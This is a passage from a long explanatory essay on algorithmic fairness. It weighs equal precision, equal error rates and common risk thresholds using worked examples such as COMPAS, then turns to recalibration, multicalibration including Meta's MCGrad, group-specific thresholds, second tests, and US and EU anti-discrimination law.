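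| Base rates | Precision in both groups | True positive rate in both groups | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 80% | 70% | 7.5% and 5.8% |
| 30% and 10% | 80% | 70% | 7.5% and 1.9% |
| 30% and 10% | 50% | 70% | 30.0% and 7.8% |

With similar base rates and a precise rule, the remaining gap in false positive rates is under 2 percentage points, and an operator could shrink it further by letting precision differ slightly too. With base rates of 30% and 10% and a precision of 50%, the gap is 22 points. The middle row is harder to judge because the gap is less than 6 points, but people without the condition are almost four times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other.

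In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues used five real data sets and found many models that equalized both precision and error rates to within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar relax the problem differently, according to Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). They require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it.

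All of these results take base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty instead let people change their behaviour in response to the rule. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax law, and complying costs some people more than others. The operator sees only an imperfect signal of what each person did, and flags those it judges to have complied, who each receive a reward r. Complying raises the chance of the reward from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR). A group's base rate of compliance is the share of members whose cost is no more than that figure.

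The operator can then achieve equal error rates and equal precision in two steps. It first randomizes some of its decisions, separately for each group, until the true and false positive rates match across groups. It then sets a different reward for each group so that the same share of each complies. In one of the paper's examples, 50% of one group would comply without a reward, but only 16% of the other, whose costs are higher. Rewarding only the second group raises its share to 50%.

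In that example, the same favourable decision is worth something only to members of one group. Penn and Patty prove that unequal rewards are unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. Otherwise a common reward may work, and in another example it raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third example, the only common stake that works is a penalty for complying, which cuts compliance to 16% in both groups, from 50% in one and 84% in the other. The model also applies only where people can still change what the operator wants to predict. The paper acknowledges that a medical diagnosis or a past crime doesn't respond to incentives.

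### Equal precision

If the groups' base rates differ substantially and nobody can change them, an operator has to choose a standard. The case for equal precision runs as follows:

1. A flag is evidence about a person, and officials decide how to treat the person partly on the strength of it.
2. The same evidence should carry the same weight whichever group the person belongs to.
3. The weight of a flag is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
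4. Precision should therefore be equal across groups.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) illustrates the appeal of equal precision with an invented disease test for two peoples, the Greens and the Blues. Of 100 Greens, 66 are sick, and the test is positive for 60 of the sick and 20 of the healthy. Of 100 Blues, 38 are sick, and the test is positive for 16 of the sick and 5 of the healthy. Precision is about 75% for both, so a doctor who sees a positive result knows how confident to be without knowing the patient's group. Northpointe defended COMPAS on roughly these grounds.

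The main objection, infra-marginality, is to the third premise. Precision was 78% in group E and 66% in group F, although a given score meant the same risk in both. Closing that gap by flagging only a random subset of the people at 0.6 in F would treat people with identical risks differently.

A defender of equal precision can reply that a caseworker who sees only the flag cannot tell a score of 0.6 from one of 0.9. For that caseworker, precision is the right degree of confidence, and assuming 78% for someone in F would be a mistake with consequences for that person. This is a good reply, but it supports telling the caseworker the score, or the precision in each group, more than it supports moving anybody's threshold.

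Hellman doubts that equal precision is mainly a matter of fairness. In her view it concerns what to believe, and belief does not settle what to do. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby found in a house with a bat, even while thinking infection very unlikely, because missing a case would be fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find against him in a civil one. Lower precision can even favour a group. If an exam gives undeserved good marks to poorly prepared men, a good mark is weaker evidence that a man is well prepared, but most people would not call the exam unfair to men as a group compared with women.

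Her point about beliefs is weaker where officials act on every flag without further thought. The flag then determines how they treat the person, and low precision means that many of the people they burden are innocent. However, precision alone doesn't show how likely an innocent person is to be flagged. At a raw threshold of 2 in the normal model, that chance is the same in A and B, although a much larger share of flags are wrong in B.

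### Equal treatment of equal risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel start from what justifies a burden. Take the detention of defendants before trial. Detaining someone has a cost, and it prevents a crime with a probability equal to that person's risk. Detention is therefore worthwhile if

risk ≥ cost of detention / value of preventing the crime.

If preventing the crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the threshold is 50%. The formula doesn't include a person's group, so as long as the harms and benefits are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too. Any other rule would detain some people while releasing others who are more dangerous. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that most violent crime happens between people who know each other, so the threshold that is best overall is often also best for each community.

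Under this argument, thresholds can differ between groups if the harms differ. Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. That reason would apply even if the base rates were equal.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a related view about predictions with an example that removes all the social complications. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land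 heads exactly as often as expected, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| "Tails" predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |

The algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other method can be expected to predict better. Yet the rooms differ on every measure in the table except the base rate. Hedden considers eleven proposed criteria of fairness and finds that the algorithm violates all but one, calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. He allows, however, that violating one of them may be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration alone may not be enough for fairness.

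*People Are Not Coins*, a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, argues that the coin example does not apply to most automated systems in use today, and that some of the rejected criteria may even be necessary for them. One important difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a recidivism score gives the rate of rearrest among people who share a few recorded facts. The score therefore depends on which facts somebody decided to record, and two people may be rated as equal risks only because the system has little information about either of them.

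The most serious problem for a single threshold on risk is that, as with redlining, poor data about one group can make the threshold misjudge many of its members even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that operators should use the most accurate estimates they can make, so neglecting useful data is a fault. Long similarly separates the duty to impose as little risk of error as possible from the duty to spread that risk without favouring a group. Hellman thinks that a demand for the best available test is not a complaint about unequal treatment, since everyone is subject to the same poor test.

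Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that if a model performs worse for a group that society has systematically disadvantaged, this can be grounds for criticising the model, even apart from the decisions that follow. Their view fits cases where the poor performance was avoidable, such as when developers trained a model mostly on data from other groups. It is less clear what their view requires when no better data exist, because an operator could then equalise performance only by making predictions worse for everyone else.

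Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as a bank's profits, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel also say that a bank's best threshold need not be society's, but they would still apply one threshold once somebody has settled the right trade-off.

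### Equal chances for people without the condition

Someone who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a high-risk label, whatever others in the same group do. If all such people have an equal claim to be left alone, and the false positive rate measures how often a system fails to respect that claim, then the false positive rate should be equal across groups. ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS relied on this idea. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) offers different support for it by showing that, under certain conditions, equal error rates are equivalent to a standard that economists call envy freeness, while equal precision is equivalent to one the paper calls "prejudice freeness".

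Long denies that a group's false positive rate is the risk its members face. He imagines a teacher marking two sections of a course where every paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

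A grade of B is right 80% of the time in both sections. Filbert wrote an A paper in section 2 but got a B, and he complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as he would have been in section 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section, because the teacher was equally reliable in both.

Whether that is right depends on why the teacher made these mistakes. If the teacher applied the same rubric to every paper regardless of section, the A papers in section 2 must have looked more like B papers, and Filbert's would have received a B in either section. But if the teacher marked down doubtful papers in section 2 because that section is weaker on average, the same paper would have earned an A in section 1, and Filbert has a strong complaint.

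The normal model resembles the second case. People without the condition have the same distribution of raw scores in A and B, and the operator applies a common risk threshold of 74% by flagging scores of 2 or more in A and 2.9 or more in B. Someone who scores 2.5 is flagged in A but would not be in B. That score carries a higher risk in A only because A has the higher base rate, so treating people at equal risk alike requires the operator to flag some people partly because of their group.

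Hedden discusses a version of this problem in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in one room land heads 10% of the time and all those in the other 30% of the time. Only a prediction based on the room is calibrated. He is inclined to keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. That is easiest to accept when it helps people whom a score that ignores group membership has treated too harshly, as with women and COMPAS, and much harder when an innocent person comes under suspicion because of how other members of their race behave. Knowing more about each individual reduces this difficulty without removing it, because group membership then adds less to the prediction.

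The false positive rate also has faults as a measure, whatever one thinks of the principle. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and flagged everyone above 25% for detention, which gave Black defendants the higher false positive rate. They then deliberately blurred the estimates for Black defendants by giving people at high and low risk the same average estimate. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than random. By then, which Black defendants were detained depended mostly on chance rather than on how dangerous they were.

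A harmful policy can also lower a group's false positive rate. If prosecutors began charging many Black people with minor drug offences, the new defendants would mostly be low-risk and go free before trial. They would increase the number of Black defendants who do not reoffend without adding to the number wrongly detained, so the rate would fall.

Equalising false positive rates by moving thresholds also causes harm. If 25% is the right threshold, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful way to equalise these rates in Broward County is to set thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Some white defendants would then stay in jail even though their risk is too low to justify it. Black communities would suffer more violent crime, to the extent that victims live in the same communities as offenders.

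Hellman defends a weaker claim, that a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate could be a sign of a double standard. This ratio reflects how a system balances the two kinds of mistake. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, while airport security would rather search many harmless travellers than miss a terrorist. Everyone would recognise discrimination if juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones. In Hellman's disease example, the ratio is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues.

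She concedes that unequal ratios can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in the group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, far more people would go free for each person convicted, even though the standard of proof had not changed. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to check the data and ask where the difference in base rates came from.

The ratio is not a very selective warning signal. In the normal model with one risk threshold of 74%, it is 16 times as high in A as in B, although the operator applies the same standard to both. In Broward County, the ratio was almost the same for men and women, about 0.86 and 0.82, although COMPAS overstated women's risk by around two points on its scale. An auditor who relied on the ratio would have investigated the comparison by race and passed the comparison by sex.

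### The older debate about tests

Psychologists faced similar choices half a century ago, when they argued over whether tests for college places and jobs were fair. In 1968 T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased for a group if it consistently predicts performance that is too high or too low for its members, a standard close to calibration. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still shut out many capable people, because groups often differ more in their test scores than in how well they later do. He wanted the share of each group that qualifies to match the share that would succeed. As Long notes, Hunter and Schmidt had observed by 1976 that definitions resembling calibration and equal false positive rates "almost invariably conflict". Recent writers on algorithms largely overlooked this work.

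Thorndike's standard also conflicts with a single risk threshold. At a threshold of 74% in the normal model, the operator flags 36 people in A for every 100 who have the condition, but only 10 for every 100 in B. Benjamin Eva has proposed a comparable standard for scores, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A score that is calibrated within groups always passes, because its average in each group is the base rate. A score of 0.2 for everyone fails if the base rates are 30% and 10%. But scoring every member of a group at that group's base rate also passes, so base rate tracking cannot rule out coarse scoring that resembles redlining.

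### Base rates that come from past injustice

All of these standards take the base rate as given. One objection is that it may be wrong, for example when arrests are used to measure crime. Another objection, which Hellman calls compounding injustice, applies even if the base rate is accurate. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that Black defendants left school early more often because their schools were worse. A system that uses education then treats people more harshly because they were treated unfairly before. Her second example does not depend on group membership. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner extends the original wrong into a new area, even though its prediction is correct.

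Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helps explain differences in reoffending, but argue that this doesn't make an estimate of somebody's present risk inaccurate, and that altering the score may not improve policy. Hedden would look for the remedy elsewhere. He compares the problem to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which falls hardest on poorer people. A government can cut the taxes of low earners instead of abandoning the charge or complicating it with exemptions.

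The comparison works only if somebody makes the tax cut. A parole board cannot improve schools, and a prisoner it refuses to release gains nothing from a reform that never happens. The board must also consider the prisoner's possible victims, who may have suffered the same injustice. For this reason the legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a system by its total effect on a minority, including members it never scores. Hellman compares only the people who receive scores, because she asks whether the system treats them fairly relative to each other.

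Mayson, a legal scholar who has written on race and criminal risk assessment, argues that if the state cannot measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk cannot justify coercion. Mayson also argues that where the state can measure a risk reliably, it should try to respond with support instead of restraint.

### A burden and a benefit

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. Under this principle, the dispute is largely about which features justify unequal outcomes. For a fraud inquiry, one answer is having cheated, which leads to equal error rates, and another is giving reasonable grounds for suspicion, which leads to treating people with equal risk equally.

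Suppose a benefits office investigates claimants in groups A and B, each with 1,000 members, and the condition is a false claim. The office can use either the same raw threshold of 2 for both groups or the same risk threshold of 74%, which changes nothing in A.

| Per 1,000 claimants | A, either rule | B, raw threshold of 2 | B, risk threshold of 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims found | 93 | 31 | 8 |
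| Honest claimants investigated | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| Share of honest claimants investigated | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 85% | 60% | 83% |

The raw threshold gives honest claimants in both groups the same chance of being investigated, while the risk threshold gives the groups almost equal precision. Under the raw threshold, an honest claimant in B can object that the office investigates people in B with a 42% chance of having made a false claim, but leaves alone people in A with a chance of up to 74%. Changing to the risk threshold spares 18 honest people in B an investigation and harms no honest person in A, so on these numbers, keeping the raw threshold for the sake of equal false positive rates only makes honest members of B worse off.

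Honest claimants in A might instead ask for a higher threshold for their group. If the office raised it to 2.9, it would investigate 0.2% of honest people in both groups. But it would find only 24 false claims in A instead of 93, and would investigate there only when the risk of a false claim was at least 92%. If an inquiry is so unpleasant that a risk of at least 92% is needed to justify one, the same standard should apply in B, where the raw threshold would rise to 3.8. The false positive rates would then be unequal again. Any good objection that claimants in A have to the investigations applies in both groups, and meeting it does not make the rates equal.

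Low precision is less of a problem for the people flagged when a flag brings help. Suppose a clinic offers extra care to everyone with at least a 12% risk of a serious illness. Precision is 44% in A and 30% in B, but a healthy person in B who gets some unneeded check-ups has little to complain about if the care is harmless. The clinic pays for those check-ups. The sick patients who aren't flagged lose out, and they make up 7% of the sick in A and 27% in B.

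The clinic could equalise those shares by lowering the risk threshold in B to about 3.5%. It would then treat about 305 more people for every 1,000 in B, of whom 21 are sick. If the clinic has enough money, that may be worth doing, though it would be odd to refuse the same care to someone in A with a 5% risk. If the number of places is fixed, a place given to someone at the new threshold in B is less than a third as likely to reach a sick patient as one given to someone at the 12% threshold in A.

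Equal false positive rates would be a particularly poor standard here, because a false positive is a healthy person who gets help they don't need. Long illustrates this with an imaginary scheme that pays cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would receive the money. In practice, Chouldechova notes, federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts at reducing risk, which may benefit the people it rates as high-risk.

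## Separate thresholds, recalibration and the law

An operator can narrow a precision gap by changing the scores, giving groups different thresholds, or checking flagged people again before acting. Each correction equalises something different, and usually makes the system miss more true cases. Several corrections also require the operator to treat people differently by race or sex, which the law often forbids.

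### Recalibration by group

Recalibration replaces each group's scores with the share of people at that score who turn out to have the condition. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the log odds of the condition, so it has only an intercept and a slope to estimate. In the normal model, the fitted lines would be exactly right:

log odds in A = 1.5s − 1.97

log odds in B = 1.5s − 3.32.

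The slopes are equal, and the intercepts differ by the logarithm of 3.9, the ratio of the two groups' base-rate odds. The operator then applies one threshold to the recalibrated risk. As before, a threshold of 74% nearly closes the precision gap but flags only 8% of the true cases in B.

Recalibration needs verified outcomes from every group and a record of each person's group at the time of the decision. It is imprecise for small groups, even in this simple model. Suppose the operator has outcomes for 100 people in B, and 10 of them have the condition. The 95% interval for the base rate is about 5.5% to 17%. Even if the slope is known exactly, the raw score that corresponds to a 74% risk could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 3.3.

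### Many overlapping groups

A score that is calibrated for each race can still be miscalibrated for older women, or for the creditworthy members of a poor community. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to address this. The operator chooses a tolerance α and a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Each group must make up at least some minimum share of the population, and a simple rule applied to the data must be able to identify its members. The score is multicalibrated if, in every group and at every score v, the true share with the condition among people who receive that score is within α of v.

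Their algorithm corrects the score repeatedly:

1. Start with any score, and sort people into narrow bands by their current score.
2. In each band, compare the score with the share of people who have the condition, separately for every group in the collection.
3. If a group in some band is off by more than α, move the scores of its members in that band to the observed share.
4. Sort people into bands again, and repeat until no group in any band is off by more than α.

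Suppose 400 people all score 0.2, with 100 in each combination of sex and age. The condition affects 10% of younger women, 20% of older women, 20% of younger men and 30% of older men. The collection of groups contains women, men, older people and younger people, but no combinations. Correcting by sex moves the women to 0.15 and the men to 0.25. Among the people at 0.15, 20% of the older ones and 10% of the younger ones have the condition, so the algorithm corrects their scores by age, and it does the same at 0.25. All four combinations end up with the right score.

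The corrections have to stop eventually, because each one lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero. If the people in a correction make up a share w of the population and their scores are off by d, moving the scores lowers the error by about w × d². The corrections therefore also tend to improve the predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated score whose mean squared error is at most 6α above that of the best predictor in the set, where α is the tolerance. This guarantee is fairly loose, since a tolerance of 0.01 allows an extra error of 0.06, and guessing 0.5 for everyone gives an error of at most 0.25.

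The number of verified outcomes that the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting many groups requires few extra outcomes. Making the scores more accurate requires many more, since halving α, the allowed error in the scores, multiplies the required sample by about 45. Halving the minimum group size multiplies it by about 2.8. Computing time normally grows in proportion to the number of groups, and under standard cryptographic assumptions any algorithm will face a steep increase for some collections of groups.

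Multicalibration also takes the data as given. If lenders approved few members of a community in the past, or recorded little about them beyond membership, a developer may have no way to learn who would repay. Multicalibration's advantage is that it makes the developer look for differences within groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A multicalibrated score must be accurate among Ashkenazi Jews and among everyone else, and the company could not simply use ancestry as its prediction.

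### Multicalibration at Meta

Until recently, few companies used multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs on hundreds of models at Meta and produces more than a million predictions a second. The user lists the features that matter, such as age and country, without having to define groups. The algorithm uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

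1. Add the model's current prediction to the list of features.
2. Fit a set of trees to the outcomes. A tree can split on age, country and current prediction together, so one branch might hold people under 30 whose prediction is between 0.4 and 0.5. If predictions for that branch are too high, the tree lowers them.
3. Rescale the result slightly, which reduces the number of trees needed later.
4. Put the new predictions in place of the old ones and repeat.
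5. Stop when another round no longer improves predictions on data kept aside for the purpose. If even the first round does not help, keep the original model.

On eleven public data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by an average of 56% when the test covered a very large set of possible groups, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. On short lists of groups that researchers had chosen in advance, MCGrad's average reduction was 54%, against 51% for a recent method that was given the list, and MCGrad was the best method on only five of the eleven data sets. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

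Meta then tested MCGrad on live traffic in 27 experiments against models that already used Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better in 24, and Meta switched those models to it. Across 120 models on a second platform, MCGrad reduced calibration error for 86% and increased the area under the precision-recall curve for 77%. The median model's calibration error roughly halved.

Platt scaling applies the same rule to everyone's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. MCGrad uses each person's features, so it can change the ranking and raise the area under the precision-recall curve, in one model from 0.53 to 0.66. That area fell by 2% or more in a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these failures and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations. They also warn that the safeguards may not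 hold if the population changes after training.

The production results measure each model's performance over all its users, so they are evidence that multicalibration can be worth using, but weaker evidence about any particular demographic group. Even a perfectly multicalibrated score would not equalise precision across groups, because infra-marginality would remain.

### Forcing precision to be equal

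Separate thresholds can make precision equal in the two groups. In the normal model, precision in A is 85% at a raw threshold of 2, and raising the threshold in B from 2 to about 3.04 gives B the same precision. But the share of true cases found in B falls from 31% to 6%. Out of 1,000 people in B, the rule correctly flags 6 instead of 31 and wrongly flags 1 instead of 20.

The operator could instead match B's 60% by lowering the threshold in A to 0.78, but the number of people wrongly flagged in A would rise from 16 to 153 per 1,000.

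Separate thresholds cannot always equalize precision across groups. Canetti and colleagues point out that if everyone in a group has the same score, the group's precision equals its base rate whatever the threshold. But if two groups' calibrated scores cover the same range, separate thresholds can give both groups the same precision, at any value between the higher base rate and the top score. This requires that the rule be allowed to flag a random share of the people exactly at a threshold.

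Whether equal precision helps a disadvantaged group depends on what a flag does. Canetti and colleagues give an example in which flagged applicants get loans. In the privileged group, the number of people rises with the chance of repaying, and in the disadvantaged group it falls. To give both groups a precision of 77%, the bank must set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group. If the number of people rises linearly from zero in the privileged group and falls linearly to zero in the disadvantaged group, the thresholds are about 0.48 and 0.66, respectively. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would then get a loan in the privileged group but be refused in the disadvantaged group.

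With a common threshold of 0.48, the bank would lend to about 53% of the people in the disadvantaged group who would repay, at a precision of 65%. Requiring equal precision would cut that share to 27%, while the bank would still lend to 89% of the people in the privileged group who would repay.

When a flag is a burden, equalising precision can also work against a disadvantaged group if its base rate is higher. The group with the more reliable flags gets the lower threshold, so more of its members are flagged. On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues found that equalising precision produced a stricter rule for Black defendants than for white ones. In Broward County, women's flags were less reliable than men's, so equalising precision would give women the higher threshold and flag fewer of them.

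### When the best rule flags the wrong people

An operator that must equalise precision still pursues its own aims, which can lead to strange rules. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derived the rule that serves the operator best under equal precision. In one example, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without the constraint it lends to everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The base rate of repayment is 39% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller group, which is a tenth of the size.

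Under that rule, 51% of loans in the larger group and 63% in the smaller one are repaid. Raising precision in the larger group would mean refusing many profitable loans, so the bank earns more with a common precision of 56%. The smaller group's base rate is 60%, so its precision would be too high even if the bank lent to everyone in it. The bank can lower that precision to 56% with the fewest refusals by turning away the applicants most likely to repay. Its most profitable rule refuses the most creditworthy 12% of the smaller group, those with at least an 84% chance of repaying, and lends to the rest.

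The result holds generally. Once the groups share a fixed target precision, the average profit per loan is also fixed, so the bank wants to make as many loans as possible. It does this by lending to the highest-scoring applicants first in a group whose base rate is below the target precision, and to the lowest-scoring first in a group whose base rate is above it.

How much equal precision distorts decisions depends on the weights the operator assigns to errors. Baumann and colleagues trained their own model on the COMPAS data and calculated thresholds for detaining white and non-white defendants.

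| How errors count | Common threshold | Precision under it, white / non-white | Thresholds for equal precision, white / non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 0.50 | 65% / 68% | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Wrongful detention ten times the penalty | 0.85 | 92% / 92% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Missed reoffender ten times the penalty | 0.15 | 42% / 50% | 0.27 / 0.05 |

In the first two cases the correction is slight. In the third, the court would detain non-white defendants with a risk as low as 5% and release white defendants with a risk of 26%. If the non-white group were much smaller, the best rule would release its riskiest members.

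Equalising both precision and the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who have the condition, is harder still, and separate thresholds usually cannot do it. Benger and Ligett worked out exactly which rule is best when scores take a finite number of values and are calibrated within groups. For each group, they map every pair of precision and false omission rate that some rule can produce. Thresholds, with a random choice among people exactly at the threshold, give the outer edge of this region, and mixing in random flags gives the points inside. The groups can share a pair only if it lies in every group's region. The most accurate rule lies on the edge of the overlap, and their algorithm traces that whole edge.

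Groups E and F, in which everyone scores 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, illustrate such a rule. A threshold of 0.5 classifies 84.6% of the 200 people correctly, with a precision of 78% in E and 66% in F. The best rule under both constraints gives each group a precision of 82% and a false omission rate of 17.7%. It flags everyone at 0.9 and uses a lottery to flag 55% of the people at 0.6 in E but 9% in F, even though they all have the same 60% risk. Accuracy falls only to 82.2%, but the rule finds 38 true cases instead of 52.

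On American credit scores, Benger and Ligett obtained a common precision of 91% for white and Black borrowers, but this lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, from 88.2% to 86.8%. The false omission rate rose to 23%, higher than either group's under a single threshold, so in both groups a larger share of the people refused loans would have repaid. On census income data, equalising these measures for men and women lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The regions overlap less as the number of groups grows, and with enough groups there may be no common rule.

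Requiring only approximate equality makes the problem easier. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) lets the operator set how far each measure may differ between groups. For each candidate value of precision, the method searches mixtures of thresholds for the one with the lowest loss. On COMPAS and census income data, it brought flagging rates, error rates and precision close to equality at the same time, with little drop in accuracy. It still decides some cases at random and requires everyone's group as an input.

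### Abstaining and second checks

An operator can also decline to decide some cases. Canetti and colleagues give each group two thresholds. The system flags people above the upper one, clears people below the lower one and refers those in between to somebody else. On the COMPAS data, they could roughly equalise both precision and the false omission rate across groups among the decided cases while referring fewer than 20% of defendants. The thresholds were much stricter for Black than for white defendants.

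They also found a way to equalise precision, the false omission rate and both error rates at once. The operator refers people until the remaining scores have the same distribution in every group. This could mean referring 4 of the people at 0.6 and 26 of those at 0.9 in group E, and 30 of those at 0.1 in group F. Each group then has 70 people left, with 50 at 0.1, 16 at 0.6 and 4 at 0.9, so any rule that ignores group membership gives the same results in both.

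The equality holds only among the people the system decides on. The operator has referred most of the clearest cases in E, people with a 90% chance of having the condition, and their outcomes depend entirely on the second decision-maker. On the COMPAS data, this method meant referring 67% of white defendants or, if only Black defendants were referred, 36% of all defendants. When base rates differ, no arrangement of referrals can make the whole process satisfy all the measures unless the second decision-maker is perfect.

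Checking flagged people again is a simpler use of a second decision, and it can treat everybody alike. Suppose the operator keeps a raw threshold of 2 in the normal model and gives every flagged person the yes-or-no test from the first example, which detects 80% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A positive result on this test multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 8 in both groups.

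| Correction | Precision in A | Precision in B | Correct flags per 1,000 in B | Wrong flags per 1,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, raw threshold of 2 | 85% | 60% | 31 | 20 |
| Recalibration, risk threshold of 74% | 85% | 83% | 8 | 2 |
| Equal precision, raw threshold of 3.04 in B | 85% | 85% | 6 | 1 |
| Raw threshold of 2, then a second test | 98% | 92% | 25 | 2 |

Adding the second test finds four times as many true cases in B as setting thresholds for equal precision, with about as many wrong flags. It needs no group labels, but it requires 51 extra tests per 1,000 people in B and 108 in A, and it misses a fifth of the true cases that the first rule found. The calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. That is doubtful when the second test relies on the same picture as the first, as in police face searches.

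The simplest measure is to tell whoever acts on a flag how often flags are right in the flagged person's group. This changes no thresholds, so every true case already flagged stays flagged. A caseworker who knows that a flag in B is right 60% of the time will look for more evidence before stopping somebody's benefits. The 60% is an average over people with a 42% risk and people with much higher risks, so a recalibrated probability for each person is more useful than one figure for the group.

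### Law in the United States

American employers cannot use most of these corrections in hiring tests. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, so that employers may not adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group.

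The wording covers recalibration by group as well as separate thresholds, and probably also a multicalibrated score that takes race or sex as an input. It does not stop an employer from giving everyone a second test. Courts have allowed one kind of difference, in physical fitness standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require fewer push-ups of female trainees than of male ones because the two standards demanded the same level of fitness.

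Title VII also restricts tests that treat everyone alike. An employer may be liable for a practice that excludes one group much more often than another, called a disparate impact, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer is liable if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. Disparate impact depends on selection rates, not precision. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparate impact.

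If a flag in the normal model is a job offer, a threshold of 2 selects 108 of every 1,000 people in A and 51 in B, so B's selection rate is 47% of A's. Raising B's threshold to equalise precision would lower B's number to 7 per 1,000 and the ratio to about 7%. An employer that did this would break the ban on separate cutoffs and make the disparate impact worse.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their pending cases. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its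 rules for organisations that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the disparate-impact provision of Title VII. The federal law against age discrimination allows similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 or over pursue a collective claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that screening software had a disparate impact on older people. American employers now face less risk of federal enforcement over unequal selection rates, but the ban on separate cutoffs is unchanged.

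### Law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to disclose how well they work, but it does not set a required level of precision or require equal precision across groups. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and some police work. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom the customer will use it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the accuracy for those groups as well as the overall expected accuracy.

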